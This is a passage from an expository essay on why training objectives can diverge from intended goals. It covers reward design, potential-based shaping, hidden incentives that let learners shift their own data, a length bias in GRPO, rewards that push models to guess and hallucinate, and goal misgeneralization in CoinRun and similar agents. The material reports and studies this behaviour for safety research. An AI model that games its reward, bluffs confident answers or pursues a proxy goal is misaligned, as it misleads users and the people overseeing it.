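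This does not contradict Gans's theorems, because one of his two assumptions fails. The diminishing-value condition holds if the weights are scaled to 0.99 and 0.01 and the ordinary weights are 1, but neither model's posteriors are a contraction of the other's. His test also shows this, because the curves of average excess risk cross. At a cut-off of 1%, the average excess risk is 0.030 for the ordinary model and 0.033 for the weighted one, but at 5% it is 0.017 for the ordinary model and 0.007 for the weighted one. A hospital with the higher cut-off should prefer the ordinary model, because it could then treat only the 10% group, whereas with the weighted model it would also treat the 2% group.

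An omnipredictor could serve both hospitals, but it would need a third output. If the engineer can add one, ordinary training keeps all three groups apart, and each hospital can apply its own cut-off. Weighting is justified only if the model cannot keep a distinction that the hospital needs. Hu and colleagues mention a realistic reason for accepting such limits: people may want a model simple enough to explain, such as a shallow decision tree, and training these models on the decision at least optimizes for the best decisions they can make.

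Weighting does not always fix a limited model's decisions. Suppose a missed case is only 60 times as bad as a false alarm, which puts the cut-off at about 1.6%. The right decisions for the three groups are the same as before. But merging the lower two groups now gives a weighted loss of 1.612, and merging the upper two gives 1.620, so weighted training merges the lower two and the hospital leaves the 2% group untreated. Weighted training merges the upper two only when the ratio is above about 68 to 1. The weighted loss uses the correct ratio of harms in every case, but it is still a substitute for the harm that results from the decisions. A model trained on the decisions themselves would merge the upper two groups in both examples.

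### Comparisons on real data

Real models fall between a two-value checklist and a model that contains the truth, so the choice is partly empirical. *Predict-then-optimize or predict-and-optimize?* (Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues, 2022) compares the methods on nine real-world datasets from different fields, with particular emphasis on costs that vary from case to case. In fraud detection, for example, missing a fraudulent payment costs more when the payment is larger.

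The cut-off for investigating a payment can take its size into account. Suppose that an investigation costs 10 and recovers the money if the payment is fraudulent. The researchers' formula then gives a cut-off of a 1% probability of fraud for a payment of 1,000, and 10% for a payment of 100. They also considered two training losses that include the costs. One is the logarithmic loss with a separate weight for each case. The other is the average expected cost, which is linear in the output and so pushes outputs towards 0 or 1, as the absolute difference between output and truth does.

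Vanderschueren and colleagues found that the choice of decision rule generally mattered more than the choice of loss. Putting costs into the decision rule was generally more effective than putting them into training or into both. They cite two earlier studies of boosting, a method that combines many weak classifiers, that also found costs worked best in the decision.

Doing both may have performed poorly because it counts the costs twice. Training with the 99-to-1 weights already inflates the model's outputs, so applying the 1% cut-off to them would lead the hospital to treat anyone with a risk above about 1 in 9,800. Recalibrating the outputs first removes this mistake, and Vanderschueren and colleagues also examine the effect of calibration. Even so, the general pattern favours applying costs afterwards in ordinary classification, where the decision is simple and an exact cut-off is easy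 to calculate.

Decision-focused learning has had mixed results even on the kind of task it was designed for. *Performance and Interaction Assessment of Neural Network Architectures and Bivariate Smart Predict-Then-Optimize* describes a task in which two models predict different quantities for one decision. The SPO loss helped, but models trained only on it did not consistently reach the lowest regret. The well-tuned models learned very similar patterns whether trained on squared error or the SPO loss. The change of loss mainly affected the layer biases, the constants a network adds to its internal signals.

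That finding comes from one unusual task, but it suggests a compromise. If the loss mostly shifts constants, an engineer can train the model to learn the patterns with an ordinary loss and make the shift after training or in a short final stage of it. The paper recommends learning the patterns first, and the long-tail researchers reached much the same conclusion about rare classes.

### When people do not apply the rule

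Everything so far assumes that someone applies the cut-off correctly. A doctor who sees "3%" on a screen may well send the patient home, even though treatment is the right choice given the hospital's costs. Gans cites an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which radiologists received probabilities from an AI system and knew that they were well calibrated. Many still overrode confident and accurate predictions with worse judgments of their own.

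His Theorem 3 allows for this by making predictions costly to use. A user can ignore the program and act on the average risk, or pay attention to it at a price that rises with the amount of information in its output. Training with the objective gives less informative outputs under his earlier assumptions, so they are worth less but are also easier to use. If people use both programs, the one trained with the objective is better when

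*λ* × (information saved) > (decision value lost),

where *λ* is the price of attention per unit of information. There may also be a range of prices at which people would use the simpler program but ignore the more informative one altogether.

In the extreme case of the three groups of patients, a model that reported all three risks would convey 0.025 units of information about who has pneumonia, measured with natural logarithms, while the two-value model trained with weights conveys 0.015. A doctor who uses either model properly will make the right decision for every patient. The simpler model therefore loses no decision value, and it is better if taking in information requires any effort.

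But the hospital could get the same simplicity by training the three-value model without weights, applying the 1% cut-off in software, and showing the doctor only "treat" or "do not treat". This message contains exactly the same information as the two-value model's output. More generally, Gans notes that his result requires that users cannot simplify the output without effort, and that a designer who can provide risk bands or explicit recommendations can often reduce the attention users need without making the network learn less. Theorem 3 is therefore a good reason to apply the objective on the user's behalf, but it is a reason to build the objective into training only if nobody can change what the program displays.

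## Does training by reward add incentives of its own?

The X-ray networks learned from images that came with the correct diagnosis. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent instead tries actions and receives a number, the reward, that measures how well it is doing. Training makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. Nobody shows the agent what it should have done. Its actions also determine what it experiences next, so an agent that explores badly may never encounter the situations it needs to learn from.

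A designer who knew exactly what she wanted could use that objective directly as the reward. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, observe that researchers usually assume this is the right choice and seldom question it.

### When the designer's own goal makes a poor reward

The question came partly from biology. Natural selection favours animals that reproduce, but animals also find eating, playing and exploring rewarding. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, built this separation into simulated agents. Each agent learned from a reward function *r*, while a separate fitness function *F* scored its whole life. For a given agent, the optimal reward is

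arg max over *r* of E[*F*(*h*ᵣ)],

where *h*ᵣ is the history that results when the agent learns from *r*. Nothing in the definition requires *r* to equal *F*.

In Singh and colleagues' main experiment, an agent lives on a 6-by-6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. It gains a point of fitness for each step it is not hungry. Drinking earns no fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat, and thirst returns with 10% probability at each step. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a number to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst, over lifetimes of 75,000 steps.

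The best reward function gave a hungry agent −0.05 if it was thirsty and −0.01 if it was not. Every reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one also penalized thirst, although thirst does not count toward fitness. The penalty had to be small, because agents with too strong a reason to drink did not eat often enough. The learning algorithm is known to find the best behaviour eventually, so the penalty helps mainly because the agent's life is short. It gives the agent an immediate reason to drink, so the agent does not have to learn the value of drinking from meals that come much later.

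In another experiment, food appeared inside boxes, and only in the second half of an agent's 20,000-step life. The best of 54,000 reward functions made opening a box slightly rewarding in itself, so the agents had already learned to open boxes when the food appeared.

Sorg and colleagues proposed as a general explanation that the designer's own goal can be a poor reward for an agent with limited planning, memory or ability to model its world. One of their agents is a bird in a small grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor, and once the bird eats it, another appears in one of the other two. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible. The bird can plan arbitrarily far ahead, but it can't see a worm until it reaches one, and it doesn't remember where it has recently looked.

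They compared the designer's reward, 1 for each worm, with rewards that also encourage variety. The variety bonus is 1 − 1/*c*, where *c* is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same state. They searched over the weights on worms and variety and got these results. The totals were calculated from the published averages.

| Agent | Worms per step | Worms in 200,000 steps |
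|---|---|---|
| Acts at random | 0.0060 | 1,200 |
| Learns from the designer's reward | 0.0000086 | 2 |
| Learns from the best reward found | 0.0745 | 14,900 |
| Keeps track of where it has looked | 0.1153 | 23,060 |

The bird that learned from the designer's own goal did about 700 times worse than one that moved at random. This is probably because, after its first meal, its model of the world contained only one route to food, which led back to where it had just eaten. No worm can appear there until the bird has eaten one somewhere else. The best reward put almost seven times as much weight on variety as on worms.

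The designer wanted only for worms to be eaten, and the reward counted worms eaten. This is the closest parallel in this section to the X-ray results, because in both cases a limited learner did worse on the designer's objective when trained on that objective.

The correct objective was still useful for selecting a reward, even though it wasn't the best reward to train on. Sorg and colleagues found the better reward by simulating birds with many different rewards and keeping the one whose birds ate the most worms. This is easy in a simulated grid, but in other settings each trial could take months or do damage.

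The advantage depends on the agent's limits. In one version, the bird could see the worm but plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. The designer's reward worked perfectly once the bird could plan eight steps, which was enough to reach any worm. At shorter horizons, a better reward sometimes helped as much as planning two more steps. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits never gains from a different reward. The choice of loss would likewise hardly matter for an X-ray network without limits.

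A reward tuned for a world with a confusing dark room also worked in one with a strong fan, yielding 0.0782 worms per step against 0.0335 for the designer's reward. This is some evidence that the rewards were not tuned too closely to these worlds, which the researchers had designed to expose particular weaknesses. Sorg and colleagues also searched for a separate reward in acrobot, a standard control problem that others had invented. That reward, based on the height of a jointed arm's tip, beat the designer's reward at most settings.

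Later work named this problem *The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011) and extended it. *Optimal Rewards for Cooperative Agents* (Liu, Singh and colleagues, 2014) defined it for teams and looked for individual rewards that lead to better team performance than giving every member the team's reward. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* reports that rewards found by an evolutionary search taught agents better than the task's natural reward.

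### Hints that leave the goal alone

Adding rewards to guide an agent can change which behaviour earns the most. Suppose a robot earns 1 for reaching a charging station, and its designer adds 0.1 for every step towards the station. The robot can now earn more by stepping back and forth forever than by arriving.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to add hints without this danger. In potential-based shaping, the designer assigns each state *s* a potential, Φ(*s*), and adds

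γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

to the reward for moving from *s* to *s*′. Here γ is the discount factor, a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If potential rises towards the charging station, a step forward brings a bonus, but a step back takes it away again.

The proof is mostly a cancellation. When one adds up the discounted hints over *d* steps, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves

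γᵈΦ(*s*_d) − Φ(*s*₀).

If the agent runs forever and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero. Every way of behaving from a given starting state then receives the same total in hints, −Φ(*s*₀), so the hints don't change which behaviour is best.

The sum also shows why shaping can help an agent that plans only *d* steps ahead. The remaining term depends on where the plan ends, so a good potential gives the agent some information about what lies beyond those *d* steps.

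The bird's variety bonus is different because it depends on the bird's history and is not a difference of potentials. Sorg and colleagues point out that work on shaping aims to speed up learning of the eventual behaviour, whereas some of their limited agents do best if they never stop exploring. The variety bonus is therefore more powerful but less safe. If an engineer upgraded the bird to see the worms, most of its reward would still come from variety, and it might pass up worms in plain view. A reward chosen to make up for a weakness may have to change when the weakness goes away.

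### A new way of training, the same objective

The bird found too few ways to earn its reward. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies the opposite case, in which learners find a way to earn reward that their designers did not intend. Suppose a news service trains a program to predict which articles its readers will click. The program could become more accurate by understanding readers better, or by making them easier to predict, for instance by driving away those with unusual tastes.

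Krueger and colleagues use the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change that a learner causes in its own data. Such a shift isn't always bad. When a collision alarm works well, drivers brake and the predicted collisions don't happen. But designers usually train predictors as though their predictions had no effect on the data.

They also distinguish present incentives from revealed ones. An incentive is present if some behaviour would improve the learner's score. It is revealed if the learning algorithm would find and adopt that behaviour, given enough capacity and training. Otherwise it is hidden. Changing the algorithm can reveal an incentive even if the objective stays the same.

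They tested this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more at the current step but lowers the reward at the next step by 1. A learner that always defects earns −0.5 per step, while one that always cooperates earns 0. The researchers set the learners to maximize only the current step's reward, so the learners should defect.

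With an ordinary learning algorithm, the learners almost never cooperated. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which engineers use to tune settings such as the learning rate. It trains many learners at once and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best 20%, then slightly changes every learner's settings. The reward stayed the same, but large populations now often learned to cooperate.

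The outer loop compares learners by their reward on the last step of an interval. A learner that has been cooperating starts that step with the benefit of its previous move, so it tends to score well and get copied. This can happen even if no learner looks ahead. Larger populations were more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner, and shorter intervals gave the outer loop more chances to copy it.

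In a second test, learners had to predict two random numbers and received no reward for actions. Each number was centred on zero, so the best prediction for both was zero. However, predicting more than 0.5 for one removed all the variation from the other at the next step. Learners did not exploit this under ordinary training, but population-based training led them to accept a larger error now in exchange for a smaller one later.

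Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action from experience, also failed the dilemma test in three of five runs, even without an outer loop, cooperating about 80 to 90% of the time. If both previous moves were equally common, the average reward would be 0 for defecting and −0.5 for cooperating. But a learner tends to repeat itself, so most of its defections follow defections, and most of its cooperation follows cooperation. At the extreme, the averages become −0.5 for defecting and 0 for cooperating, which makes cooperating look better.

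Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner receives the benefit of its cooperation. In both tests this reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level of ordinary training, with some exceptions. For example, cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time with ten learners and an outer-loop update at every step.

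They also built a toy news service. Showing readers a type of article increased their interest in it, and readers who disliked what they saw came back less often. They ran 20 trials with and without population-based training, using 20 learners and an interval of ten steps. Population-based training raised accuracy faster, but it also changed the readership and readers' interests faster, and it changed interests more overall. When compared at equal accuracy, the extra shift appeared only above 60% accuracy, which suggests that only fairly competent learners could exploit it. Context swapping did not work well in this experiment.

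Krueger and colleagues think the objective was not correct. They describe performance measures as incomplete specifications, which state the goal but not the acceptable means of reaching it. The prisoner's dilemma test supports their view, because learners that cooperated earned more reward, and their behaviour counted as a failure only because the researchers had wanted short-sighted learners. Autor and colleagues call an incentive pathological if it leads to a worse result on the same objective, and by that standard the incentive to cooperate was not pathological.

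A complete objective for the news service would place some value on what happens to its readers. The experiment shows that such an omission can go unnoticed until a routine change to the training method exposes it. An engineer who watched only the ordinary learners would have had little reason to suspect the objective. But the environments were tiny and had the opportunity for shift built in, so the experiment doesn't show how often it arises in real services.

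### Longer wrong answers

Since about 2025, reinforcement learning has been a standard way to improve language models' reasoning. A model writes out its working for a mathematics question, a program checks the final answer, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. When DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero this way, the model's responses grew steadily longer, and many people took this as a sign that it was learning to reflect.

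Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, traced part of the growth to the training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO. For each question, GRPO samples a group of answers and gives answer *i* the advantage

*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − mean) / standard deviation,

where *R*ᵢ is its reward and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. It does this token by token, a token being a word or part of a word, and GRPO divides each answer's advantage by the number of tokens in it.

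If half the answers in a group are right, each wrong answer has an advantage of −1. Dividing this by the answer's length gives a penalty of 0.01 per token for a 100-token answer, but only 0.001 for a 1,000-token answer. Per token, training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones, and encourages short right answers more than long ones. A model that mostly fails should drift towards longer answers, and one that mostly succeeds towards shorter ones.

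Dividing by the standard deviation creates a second bias. The standard deviation is 0.5 when four of eight answers are right but 0.33 when only one is, so the harder question gets about 1.5 times as much weight relative to its raw rewards. Very easy questions gain weight in the same way. Unlike the hospital's 99 to 1, these weights don't reflect anyone's judgment of how much each question matters.

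The length bias in GRPO also appeared in implementations of PPO, an older algorithm. Liu and colleagues checked five open-source implementations, and all divided by answer length, although the published formula for PPO does not. They speculate that programmers carried the step over from pretraining, where every block of text has the same length and dividing by it does no harm.

Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO, drops both divisions. They compared it with the original by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics. Under both algorithms, answers grew longer as the reward rose, so the bias does not account for all of the growth. But with GRPO, answers kept growing even when improvement slowed, whereas Dr. GRPO limited the growth. On five benchmarks, the model trained with Dr. GRPO gave substantially shorter wrong answers, and its reasoning was about as accurate.

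The bias in this case came from the step from objective to update. With the two divisions, GRPO's updates no longer follow the slope of the average reward, and removing the divisions fixes this without changing the reward. The reward also left out length, and could be called incomplete because long answers cost money and take time, but that omission did not cause the bias. The weighted X-ray networks had no fault in the update step, because training followed the slope of their loss correctly.

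Other researchers agree on the direction of the bias but not on its importance. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that models trained on both right and wrong answers wrote more than models trained only on right ones, which fits the idea that weak penalties for long wrong answers cause the bias. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) derives the same pressure from GRPO's formula and predicts that it is greatest on hard training sets, where models make the most mistakes. *λ-GRPO* (2025) reports a strong length bias in almost all modern methods of this kind and describes Dr. GRPO as a partial fix.

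*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the bias does not have a very significant effect on training with GRPO itself, because the contributions of right and wrong answers roughly balance within a single training step. It finds a more pronounced effect in GSPO, a later algorithm that limits updates for whole answers instead of single tokens. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) used the unbiased algorithm to repeat a comparison of training on right and wrong answers, and found the same trends in performance. The bias therefore seems to affect the length of answers more than their accuracy.

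### Why a reward for right answers encourages guessing

The same reward of 1 or 0 has another effect, and this one comes from the reward itself. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns 0. A model with probability *q* of answering correctly earns *q* on average by guessing, so even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right is better than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues imagine two models that know the same things. Model A says when it is unsure and never makes anything up, while Model B guesses whenever it is unsure. Model B scores higher on most current benchmarks, because they also give no credit for "I don't know".

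Now let a wrong answer cost *L*. Answering earns *q* − *L*(1 − *q*) on average, so it is worthwhile only when

*q* > *L*/(*L* + 1).

This is the same rule as the hospital's treatment threshold, with the benefit of a right answer set to 1. Someone who considers a wrong answer as bad as a right one is good wants answers only when confidence is above 50%. For someone who considers it nine times as bad, the threshold is 90%. The usual reward sets *L*, the penalty for a wrong answer, to zero.

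An objective has to give a value to every decision in each state of the world, including the decision to say "I don't know". The usual reward scores a wrong answer no lower than "I don't know". That is correct for a quiz with no penalty for mistakes, where the model should guess, but it is wrong when a patient asks about a drug dose, because a made-up answer could be dangerous. Guessing in the patient's case is therefore the result of an incorrect objective.

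Kalai and colleagues place much of the blame for hallucination on benchmarks. Developers want good scores, so adding a few hallucination tests will not help much while the main tests still favour guessing. The paper proposes changing how the main tests are scored.

They also argue that models would make things up even before this stage. In pretraining, a model learns to match the distribution of a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues compare this with the simpler task of judging whether a statement is valid, and show that

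error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ.

The left side is how often the model generates errors, and the misclassification rate is how often one would go wrong using its probabilities to sort valid statements from errors. |*V*|/|*E*| is the ratio of valid statements to possible errors, which is tiny for facts such as birthdays, and δ measures a kind of miscalibration that is expected to be small after pretraining. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes.

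The usual pretraining loss is logarithmic and therefore strictly proper, but it trains a model to match a body of text, which is a different objective from stating only what one knows. Suppose a model has learned nothing about someone's birthday and gives each of 365 dates the same probability. Those probabilities are calibrated and correctly represent the model's ignorance. But if the model writes down a date drawn from them, it will be wrong 364 times out of 365. The mistake is in the choice of what to write.

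Changing how answers are scored may not eliminate all hallucinations. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) gives two other explanations besides scoring. One is a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can agree with the truth on every possible input, although their definition of hallucination seems to count "I don't know" as a failure too. The other is that models are trained on human ratings, and people prefer responses that agree with them. Those ratings would be another wrong objective, which penalizing wrong answers on benchmarks would not correct.

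### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, tried to remove the incentive to guess confidently by changing the reward. Their method, Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards or RLCR, has the model give an answer and then a confidence *p* between 0 and 1. The reward is

*a* − (*p* − *a*)²,

where *a* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the Brier loss, which is strictly proper. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence earns −0.81, while the same answer with 10% confidence earns −0.01.

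If the answer has a true probability *q* of being right, the model does best to report *p* = *q*. The average Brier loss is then *q*(1 − *q*), so the average reward is

*q* − *q*(1 − *q*) = *q*².

The average reward rises with *q*, the chance that the answer is right, so the model also does best to choose the answer with the highest *q*. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average, and one with a 30% chance earns 0.09.

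The choice of the Brier loss is important. With the logarithmic loss in its place, the average reward for an honest report would be

*q* + *q* ln *q* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *q*).

At *q* = 60% this is −0.07. A model could do better by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and reporting zero confidence, which would earn exactly 0. By this formula, a deliberately wrong answer earns more on average than the best honest attempt whenever that attempt has less than about a 65% chance of being right. A larger reward for correctness would shrink the range of questions on which this happens, but Damani and colleagues prove that it cannot eliminate the problem, because the logarithmic loss has no upper limit.

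Both versions appear to reward right answers and honest confidence, and both use a strictly proper loss, but only the Brier version gives the model an incentive to answer hard questions correctly. A designer who chose the logarithmic version would have specified the wrong objective without noticing, because its two terms each look fine alone. Damani and colleagues note that methods which reward only calibration have a similar flaw even with the Brier loss, since an answer that is certain to be wrong gets a perfect calibration score if the model reports zero confidence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the same warning and presents RLCR as a drop-in replacement for the usual reward.

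For the main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from different paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They trained with GRPO but didn't divide by the standard deviation, one of the two steps that Liu and colleagues had criticized. The table shows accuracy and calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, on HotpotQA and on six datasets not used in training.

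| Model | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other datasets | Calibration error, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, plus a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with little or no loss of accuracy. The 0.9-point difference in accuracy is nine of the 1,000 test questions, well within chance variation. Asking the model to write an analysis of its uncertainty helped, but the reward accounted for most of the improvement. RLCR without the written analysis had an error of only 0.09, while a model trained for correctness alone had an error of 0.34 even when it wrote the analysis.

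The evidence that ordinary training harms calibration is more mixed than the paper's summary suggests. On HotpotQA, training for correctness reduced calibration error from 0.53 to 0.37, perhaps because the model was already very confident and its accuracy rose closer to its confidence. On the other datasets, accuracy hardly changed and calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46. The model's training had also never required it to state its confidence.

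The row for the separate confidence model is relevant to when an objective should enter training. The engineers trained for correctness first, then trained a second model to estimate whether each answer was right. This recovered most of the benefit. On mathematics, the second model matched RLCR's calibration error of 0.10 and was better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, giving the right answer more confidence 78% of the time, against 67% for RLCR. But RLCR needs only one model, and its confidence held up somewhat better on unfamiliar questions.

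With either approach, the user still has to choose a confidence threshold below which the system withholds its answer, based on how bad a wrong answer would be, as the hospital does. RLCR's confidence is good enough for this on questions like those in training. On unfamiliar questions, its calibration error was still 0.21, and it sometimes assigned high confidence to answers that contradicted each other, so a user who accepted only answers with confidence above 90% could not rely on nine in ten of them being right.

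## Can correct rewards teach a system the wrong goal?

The learners described so far failed by doing badly on their training objective. The weighted X-ray networks ended up with a higher loss than necessary, and the bird ate almost no worms. But a system can also score perfectly throughout training and still learn the wrong goal, because several goals may lead to perfect scores on the same training cases.

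*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives an example that needs no neural network. An assistant learns to book flights by watching Alice book two trips. Alice dislikes cost (−1 per unit), stops (−5 each) and flying at night (−3). The assistant looks for weights that predict her choices, and happens to settle on +1 for cost, −5 for each stop and +2 for night flights. These weights give the following scores.

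| Trip | Flight | Alice's score | Assistant's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Cost 7, nonstop, night (chosen) | −10 | 9 |
| First | Cost 4, one stop, night | −12 | 1 |
| First | Cost 8, one stop, day | −13 | 3 |
| Second | Cost 8, nonstop, night (chosen) | −11 | 10 |
| Second | Cost 5, one stop, night | −13 | 2 |
| Second | Cost 7, one stop, day | −12 | 2 |

In every example, both sets of weights give the highest score to the flight Alice picked. Now suppose she can fly nonstop by day for 4 or nonstop by night for 9. She would score these −4 and −12, but the assistant scores them 4 and 11 and books the expensive night flight. Alice's examples were all correct, but none included a case where the two sets of weights lead to different choices, so more trips of the same kind would not have helped.

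### A coin at the end of the level

The best-known experiment on goal misgeneralization uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to a coin. The agent receives a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million steps, always with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. Then they moved the coin to random places the agent could reach. The agent still skilfully reached the end of the level but generally ignored the coin.

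The reward was correct in every level, but running right earned exactly as much as seeking the coin, so the system had no incentive to prefer the intended goal. This differs from the weighted X-ray network, for which some of the incentives to learn were weak rather than absent.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, goal misgeneralization became much rarer. An agent that only ran right would have lost at most 2% of the available reward across all the training levels, so a small difference in reward was enough to change what the agent learned. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm, spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level produced agents that could find coins anywhere in the level.

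The original agent had two parts, an actor that chose moves and a critic that estimated future reward. Training used the critic's estimates to improve the actor. Langosco and colleagues fed the critic 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor still steered the agent through it in all 114 cases. So the critic had learned to associate the wall with reward, the actor had learned to go right, and neither had learned much about the coin.

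### Capable but aimed elsewhere

The CoinRun agent was good at CoinRun, apart from the coin. Langosco and colleagues distinguish this failure from plain incompetence by asking what best explains a path *τ* that the agent takes in the new environment. One explanation is that the agent is pursuing some reward *R*, and the other is that it is a "device", following fixed reactions *d*:

*p*ₐ(*τ*) = Σ *p*(*τ* | *R*) *η*(*R*), summing over possible rewards, and

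*p*_d(*τ*) = Σ *p*(*τ* | *d*) *η*(*d*), summing over possible devices,

where *η* is how plausible each reward or device was beforehand. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns little reward in the new environment but *p*ₐ is on average greater than *p*_d. They tried this on scripted paths in a 20-by-20 grid. A walker that headed for the goal's old position came out as an agent with a probability of 0.9999. One that had memorised a single route, and wandered at random when it started anywhere else, came out at 0.07. In an environment the size of CoinRun the sums are intractable, so the definition clarifies the idea but cannot diagnose real systems.

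Shah and colleagues use a looser definition that also covers systems trained without rewards. They require that the system's behaviour in the new setting fits some goal other than the intended one, and that the system is capable of the intended task there, meaning that a little extra tuning would get it to do that task. Neither definition refers to what the system wants or represents internally.

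A demonstration by Shah and colleagues shows why competence can make things worse. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed every episode, with a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. During training, a partner bot that knew the order was sometimes present, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then paired the agent with a bot that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed this bot too, even though its inputs included its recent reward and so showed the penalties. It scored far worse than an agent moving at random. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which did far less damage.

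In another demonstration, an agent on a 14-by-14 grid collects apples for 1 point each and loses a point when a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, each of which destroys one monster. Shah and colleagues trained some agents on episodes of 25 steps and others on episodes of 100 or 200, then tested all of them for 200 steps. Monsters are nearly always around during the first 25 steps, so shields are worth having. Later, when the agents had often destroyed every monster, those trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields instead of apples, although shields had never earned them points. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had seen grids without monsters and behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200.

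The same problem can affect the hospital. Shah and colleagues cite a study by Zech and colleagues in which a network trained to classify chest X-rays was more likely to predict pneumonia for images from hospitals with sicker patients. In such data, knowing which hospital took the X-ray helps predict the diagnosis, so a network can lower its loss by recognising the hospital instead of the disease. Whether the engineers apply the 99-to-1 weighting during or after training makes no difference, because every diagnosis in the data is correct either way. "Goal" is a strained word for what an image classifier learns, and Langosco and colleagues say that goals and capabilities are hard to separate in such systems. But the hospital would have a program that performed well on its own records and failed when used elsewhere.

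### What decides which goal a system learns

Langosco and colleagues say goal misgeneralization requires two conditions. The training environment must be varied enough for the agent to learn real skills instead of memorising moves. There must also be a proxy, something that correlates with the reward during training but not later. They point out that almost every practical task meets both conditions, so the outcome depends mostly on inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training method to find some solutions before others.

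In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. The agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The reward had never distinguished colour from shape, so the preference for colour came from something about the network or its training, and nobody could have predicted it from the reward alone.

A system may also learn to pursue a proxy because it can reach the proxy sooner than the real goal. In a maze with keys and chests, an agent earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so every key was useful. When Langosco and colleagues reversed the proportions, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, though half the keys were useless. They connect this to Singh and colleagues' argument that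 limited agents can do better when rewarded for an intermediate step, as when a penalty for thirst helped an agent to eat. In the maze, the agent learned to pursue the intermediate step without being rewarded for it, and this became a handicap when keys were plentiful.

More varied training helps if it includes cases where the intended goal and the wrong one lead to different behaviour, but the designer has to think of those cases or have a way to find them. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports progress with a method that selects training levels automatically, favouring those with high regret, where the agent gets much less reward than it could. An agent that only runs right has high regret on exactly the levels where the coin is somewhere else, so the method picks those levels even if they are rare. The level generator still has to be able to produce them.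 *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that kept learning on the test levels without any information about reward there, and reports that it generalized correctly.

No one knows how often goal misgeneralization happens outside such experiments. Shah and colleagues say that many of their examples provide little evidence of how common it is, because they designed them to show the problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists goal misgeneralization alongside badly specified goals as a way a model can become misaligned, and still illustrates it with the coin example.

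### Honest answers with suspicious reasoning

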